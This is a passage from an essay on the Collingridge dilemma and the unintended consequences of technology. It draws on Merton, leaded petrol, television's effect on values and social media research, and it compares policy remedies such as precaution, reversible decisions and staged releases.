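Competition adds to the difficulty because rival firms or countries race to improve the same technology and stop looking at alternatives. Experts committed to that technology may resist criticism. Large projects are especially hard to correct. Collingridge looked at high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, which all took years of work and a great deal of money before anyone could tell whether they were mistakes.

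He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear power cuts forecast a generous rise in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use the plentiful electricity, and the forecast seems to have been right.

### Merton's five reasons

The American sociologist Robert Merton had asked more broadly why deliberate actions have results that nobody intended. His 1936 essay, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", gave five reasons.

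In a 1936 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. First, they often don't know what will happen, partly because they don't have time to find out. Second, they make errors, particularly by assuming that whatever worked before will work again. Third, they sometimes want an immediate result so badly that they ignore everything else, as browser makers arguably did when they accepted advertisers' cookies by default. Fourth, some people act because their values demand it, without considering the results. Merton cited Max Weber's account of early Protestants, who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and whose growing wealth then undermined their frugality. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and Merton thought this had encouraged them to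 organise, which helped to prevent it. More recently, warnings about the Y2K bug led people to repair their computer systems.

The Collingridge dilemma concerns decision-makers who cannot know enough in time. Merton's essay also describes some people who could have known but did not look, because they were in a hurry or thought the question irrelevant. Better forecasting would not help those people. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences must be bad.

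### What early studies can miss

Some consequences are invisible at first because they come from uses that nobody has invented yet. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* gives the laser as an example, and calls the range of uses found in its first 30 years, including precision measurement, breathtaking. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory, were at first reluctant to patent it because light had never mattered to telephones. Pulses of laser light now carry most of the world's long-distance calls and data through glass fibres.

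Other consequences appear only when most people have adopted the technology. Suppose a town's only bank has 10,000 customers and tries out a phone app on 500 of them. They like it, and nobody else notices any difference. The bank then offers the app to everyone, 9,000 people switch, and it closes its branch. The other 1,000 now have to travel to the next town for cash. The trial could not have revealed this harm, because the branch stayed open throughout.

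*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem distorts research on social media. Reviewers usually give randomised trials more weight than observational studies, and often conclude from the trials' small or conflicting results that people worry too much. But a trial in which individuals quit social media on their own has the same blind spot as the bank's.

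The product also changes during the long wait for results. A study that began when Facebook opened in 2004 and followed ten-year-olds to the age of 25 would have finished in 2019. Facebook had no news feed or phone app when it opened. The researcher J. Nathan Matias says, in the University of Cambridge's account of his work with Amy Orben, that products now change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before publication.

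By the time researchers start looking, there may also be nobody left to compare users with. Robert Kehoe was the leading American authority on lead from the 1930s, and the makers of leaded petrol paid for his research. To find out how much lead people absorb naturally, he tested villagers in Mexico who lived far from heavy traffic. He found lead in them too and concluded that some lead in the body was normal, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. His findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure, and Collingridge used him as an example of how one dominant expert can mislead a whole field.

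In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that nearly everyone's lead level was already far above natural. He and his colleagues later supported this with measurements from old Greenland ice and ancient skeletons. Loneliness and attention leave no such physical record, so researchers have to rely on whatever people measured at the time.

### When a technology changes its judges

A technology can help change what people care about, and this value change makes the fourth question much harder to answer. We need a standard to decide whether a change was a loss, and the technology may have altered that standard.

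A new technology can change the values people use to judge it. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, while cable television reached some villages and not others. Women in the villages that got cable became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. A village elder who had warned that television would corrupt the women would have been right that it would change them. If researchers had then asked the women whether television was a good thing, television would already have influenced the people answering.

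The philosophers Hillenbrink and Löhr argue in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* that a technology can create situations that existing concepts no longer cover. The mechanical ventilator is one of their examples. Before ventilators, a person who permanently stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat too, so nobody had to decide which of the two counted as death. Ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new definition of death based on the brain.

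*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* builds on the philosopher John Dewey's idea of an "indeterminate situation", in which people's usual responses no longer settle what to do. The paper separates three kinds of change. Roughly, people may apply an old value to a new case (value dynamism), alter what the value means (value adaptation) or come to hold a new one (value emergence). Privacy shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. In 1890, two years after Kodak began selling a cheap hand-held camera, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs" in an article proposing a legal right to privacy. People had long disliked being stared at, but the camera gave them a reason to want a law.

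In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) extend the Collingridge dilemma to moral standards. Early on, nobody knows how a technology will affect the values by which people will later judge it, and once that is clear, the technology is hard to change. Kudina and Verbeek propose studying values as they shift. They read online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, to see how people were working out what privacy would mean if anybody in the room might be filming.

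If values do change, later approval is weak evidence that an early critic was wrong. Suppose we put the chance that a technology has caused a real loss at 50%, where a real loss is one that would matter to somebody who knew life both with and without the technology. Suppose the technology also changes people's values, so that later generations approve of it 95% of the time if there was no loss and 90% of the time if there was. Their approval then lowers the chance of a loss only from 50% to 49%. If their values had stayed the same, and they approved only 30% of the time after a loss, their approval would lower the chance to 24%.

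Disapproval is more informative than approval, because people seldom turn against something that has shaped their tastes. With the first set of numbers, learning that a later generation disapproves raises the chance of a loss from 50% to 67%. So the fact that nearly half of young American adults wish TikTok had never existed is more interesting than the fact that most Europeans are glad to have books.

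Later judges know more than early ones. De Strata thought it disgraceful that poor men could become learned, but he had not met any of the people who benefited. We have Thomas Platter's autobiography and several centuries of evidence about what educated people can do. Someone who changes their mind after learning such things has not been corrupted by the technology.

One way to tell whether people have learned something or only adjusted is to see what they prefer after they go back. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster considered a man who prefers the country until he moves to the city, and then prefers the city. If he has learned something about cities, he will still prefer them after returning to the country, but if he has only adjusted to his surroundings, he will prefer the country again.

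In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Most came back afterwards, but they used the app over a fifth less than people who had not taken the break, and asked for less money to give it up again. Some of their attachment had apparently been habit. Nobody can run a similar experiment on reading, because an adult can't forget how to read.

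Early critics don't have neutral standards either. De Strata's standards came from a world of manuscripts, in which books were expensive and people who could copy them had a secure place, and the Indian elder's came from a village without television. If we distrust later judges because a technology shaped their values, we should also distrust earlier ones because an older technology, or the lack of one, shaped theirs. We can defend some judgements without relying on either side's tastes. The Indian women's new views are better than the old ones because beatings hurt people, regardless of television's role in changing those views. A similar argument for or against a trained memory is much harder to find.

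People may also credit technology with changes it did not cause. Harvey Brooks, writing in the journal Zygon, accepted that technology profoundly affects social values but complained of an exaggerated tendency to attribute all changes in them to it. Many people say the contraceptive pill made attitudes to sex more permissive, for example, but courts, universities and the women's movement were changing at the same time. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz compared American states that gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times, and found that women with earlier access married later and were more likely to train for professions such as law. That is good evidence that the pill affected women's lives, but it does not show how much of the change in attitudes came from the pill.

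### Does the dilemma hold?

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they still hold. Social media shows why they might not. A mature technology isn't always technically hard to change. Meta can alter a billion people's feeds overnight, and it did alter American ones around the 2020 election. Change is hard because Meta earns money from the existing design and governments can't easily make it choose another. A young technology can also be hard to control. Once a few hundred people knew how to cast type, no single ruler could have stopped printing across Europe.

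*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against several decades of regulation, mostly of health and environmental hazards. The article concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but that industrial countries have often managed it well. They have done best with three kinds of risk:

- **Familiar mechanisms.** A new factory process may be unlike any other, but its emissions are chemicals whose effects scientists already understand.
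- **Built-in precaution.** Airlines and nuclear plants have several layers of protection, and relatively few organisations run them.
- **Risks from research itself.** The danger comes from experiments and not from a product that people have already bought.

Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but according to the article, it has killed far fewer people than many predicted. The article puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 35 early deaths and 4,000 later deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. On these figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, suffered three such disasters a year and still saved lives. The comparison leaves out the towns people had to abandon, but it suggests that Collingridge underestimated what careful engineering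 can achieve.

Countries have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with broad capabilities that nobody can define precisely. Most worries about information technology belong to these harder groups. For example, the effect of social media on a teenager depends on how her friends use it. The exceptions match the record well. Perotti could see how a press would repeat an error, engineers could see how cookies would allow tracking, and Young and Yung could describe ransomware in detail. They were all describing mechanisms they already understood, whereas Sunstein was predicting how millions of people would respond to a choice of news, and he got some of it wrong.

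Another objection is that somebody often knew about the harm early, but others ignored the warning. The European Environment Agency's case studies contain many examples. Leaded petrol seems to be another, since Yandell Henderson warned about it only two years after it went on sale.

Later events give some support to both sides. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which tested a few hundred drivers and garage workers and reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It added that conditions might become very different if the fuel became widely used, and asked for further studies at public expense. Congress did not pay for them, and for decades most of the research came from Kehoe. The committee was short of evidence, as Collingridge would expect, but it knew what evidence it needed, and the government chose not to collect it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol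 for cars, stopped in 2021.

### What each remedy costs

An invented case makes it easier to compare possible remedies. In it, a new technology brings benefits worth 10 a year. Critics warn of a harm that, if real, would amount to 30 a year, leaving people worse off by 20 a year overall. It takes five years of use to find out whether the critics are right, and another five to get rid of the technology once people depend on it. The table shows how much each policy would lose over ten years compared with the best decision someone who knew the truth could have made.

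| Policy | Loss if the warning is false | Loss if the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it and deal with problems later | 0 | 200 |
| Allow it, but spend 1 a year so that it can be removed within a year | 10 | 126 |
| Release it to a tenth of the population for five years and compare them with the rest | 45 | 10 |
| Ban it for ten years | 100 | 0 |

In this example, the best policy depends on how likely the warning is to be true. Allowing the technology is best below about 12%, keeping it easy to remove is best from about 12% to 23%, a staged release is best from about 23% to 85%, and a ban is best above that. Different numbers would change these boundaries, but people who disagree about remedies may disagree only about how likely the harm is.

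The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Early modern readers adapted this way, using indexes and notebooks that no government had ordered. Thierer also complains, often rightly, that people who call for early control rarely say exactly what they would do. But his policy depends on being able to fix problems later, and Collingridge argued that this may no longer be possible by then. In the table, permission by default has by far the largest loss if the critics are right.

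Supporters of precaution would hold a technology back until there is better evidence that it is safe. This makes most sense when the harm could be permanent. If the warning is false, people lose benefits they never knew they could have had, so few complain. A complete ban also keeps researchers from learning anything about the technology, so after ten years the government in the example would know no more than when it began. Milder measures, such as Australia's age limit, leave researchers more people to study but prevent less of the harm.

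**Reversible decisions.** Collingridge wanted decision-makers to accept that they would make mistakes and to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He took this view from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists make progress by finding their errors. In practice, Collingridge's advice means keeping alternatives available, preferring small units to large ones, and avoiding heavy spending that nobody can recover. Genus and Stirling think that many people who cite him have overlooked this advice and treat the dilemma as a reason to predict consequences earlier.

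A school that follows this advice might rent tablets by the year and keep its textbooks in a cupboard. Sweden had moved much of its teaching onto screens by 2023, when its government set aside hundreds of millions of kronor for schools to buy printed books again. Switching back was expensive but possible, but a child who learned badly in the meantime can't repeat those years, and values that have changed don't change back when a decision is reversed. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who should have a say, and that small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which need large changes quickly.

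Companies already experiment on the public in a loose sense. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, describes the launch of the iPhone as a social experiment. But Apple had no comparison group, so people learned much less from the launch than they could have. The staggered arrivals of television and Facebook produced, by accident, some of the best evidence about their effects. A government or company could stagger a release deliberately and choose at random which towns or schools go first.

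A trial would have to include whole towns or schools, because testing scattered individuals would miss shared effects such as the closing of a bank branch. People in the comparison group might get the product anyway, as most of the Pittsburgh families who weren't given free internet did. Companies would lose money while they waited. The people who went first would bear a risk for everyone else, so they should at least be asked whether they agree to it.

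### Faster evidence

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias want to shorten the wait for evidence, which is five years in the invented case. If the evidence arrived after two years instead, the loss from allowing a harmful technology would fall from 200 to 140, and the loss from a staged release of a harmless one would fall from 45 to 18. Faster evidence is therefore useful whichever policy a government prefers.

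Orben and Matias (2025) begin *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether digital technology harms people at all. According to the University of Cambridge's account, Orben and Matias think a cycle keeps the science slow. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who have neither the money nor the data to do it quickly. Governments then lack the evidence they need to regulate, so the companies have little reason to spend more. Some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work until they see proof of cause and effect, and declined to pay for the studies that could supply it.

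Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms, similar to those for polluted rivers and car crashes. They also want to test remedies while basic research continues. Researchers, they say, often have to prove that a product causes harm before they can try a safer design. Under their system of "minimum viable evidence", a panel of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence justifies a test. The panel would require less evidence if a company had obstructed outside research or hidden its own. An independent body could also rank products by their potential for harm, as one already does for chemicals, which would give companies a reason to develop safer ones.

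A small test of a safer design is attractive because it wastes only a little money if the warning is false. Registries are riskier because they collect only the harms that people notice and blame on a product, and a period of public alarm would fill them with reports. In 1954 a registry of harm from comics would have received thousands, and Wertham would have cited them as evidence. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which supports the proposals, acknowledges that harms can also go unreported, since some people never learn that a company has charged them more than others. A registry can help researchers decide where to look, but they still need a comparison to find out whether the product caused the harm.

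Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) put accuracy first, arguing in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that the most effective way to prepare for research on AI and children is to correct the persistent weaknesses of earlier research on young people and the internet. This is fair, because quick surveys that compare heavy users with light users would repeat Mary Preston's mistake, however many were done. But Orben and Matias's tests of safer designs could be randomised from the start, and a three-month randomised test can provide better evidence than a ten-year survey.

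Neither approach would show whether people's standards had changed. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people before a product's release what they would count as a loss, keep the answers, and later ask those people's children the same questions.
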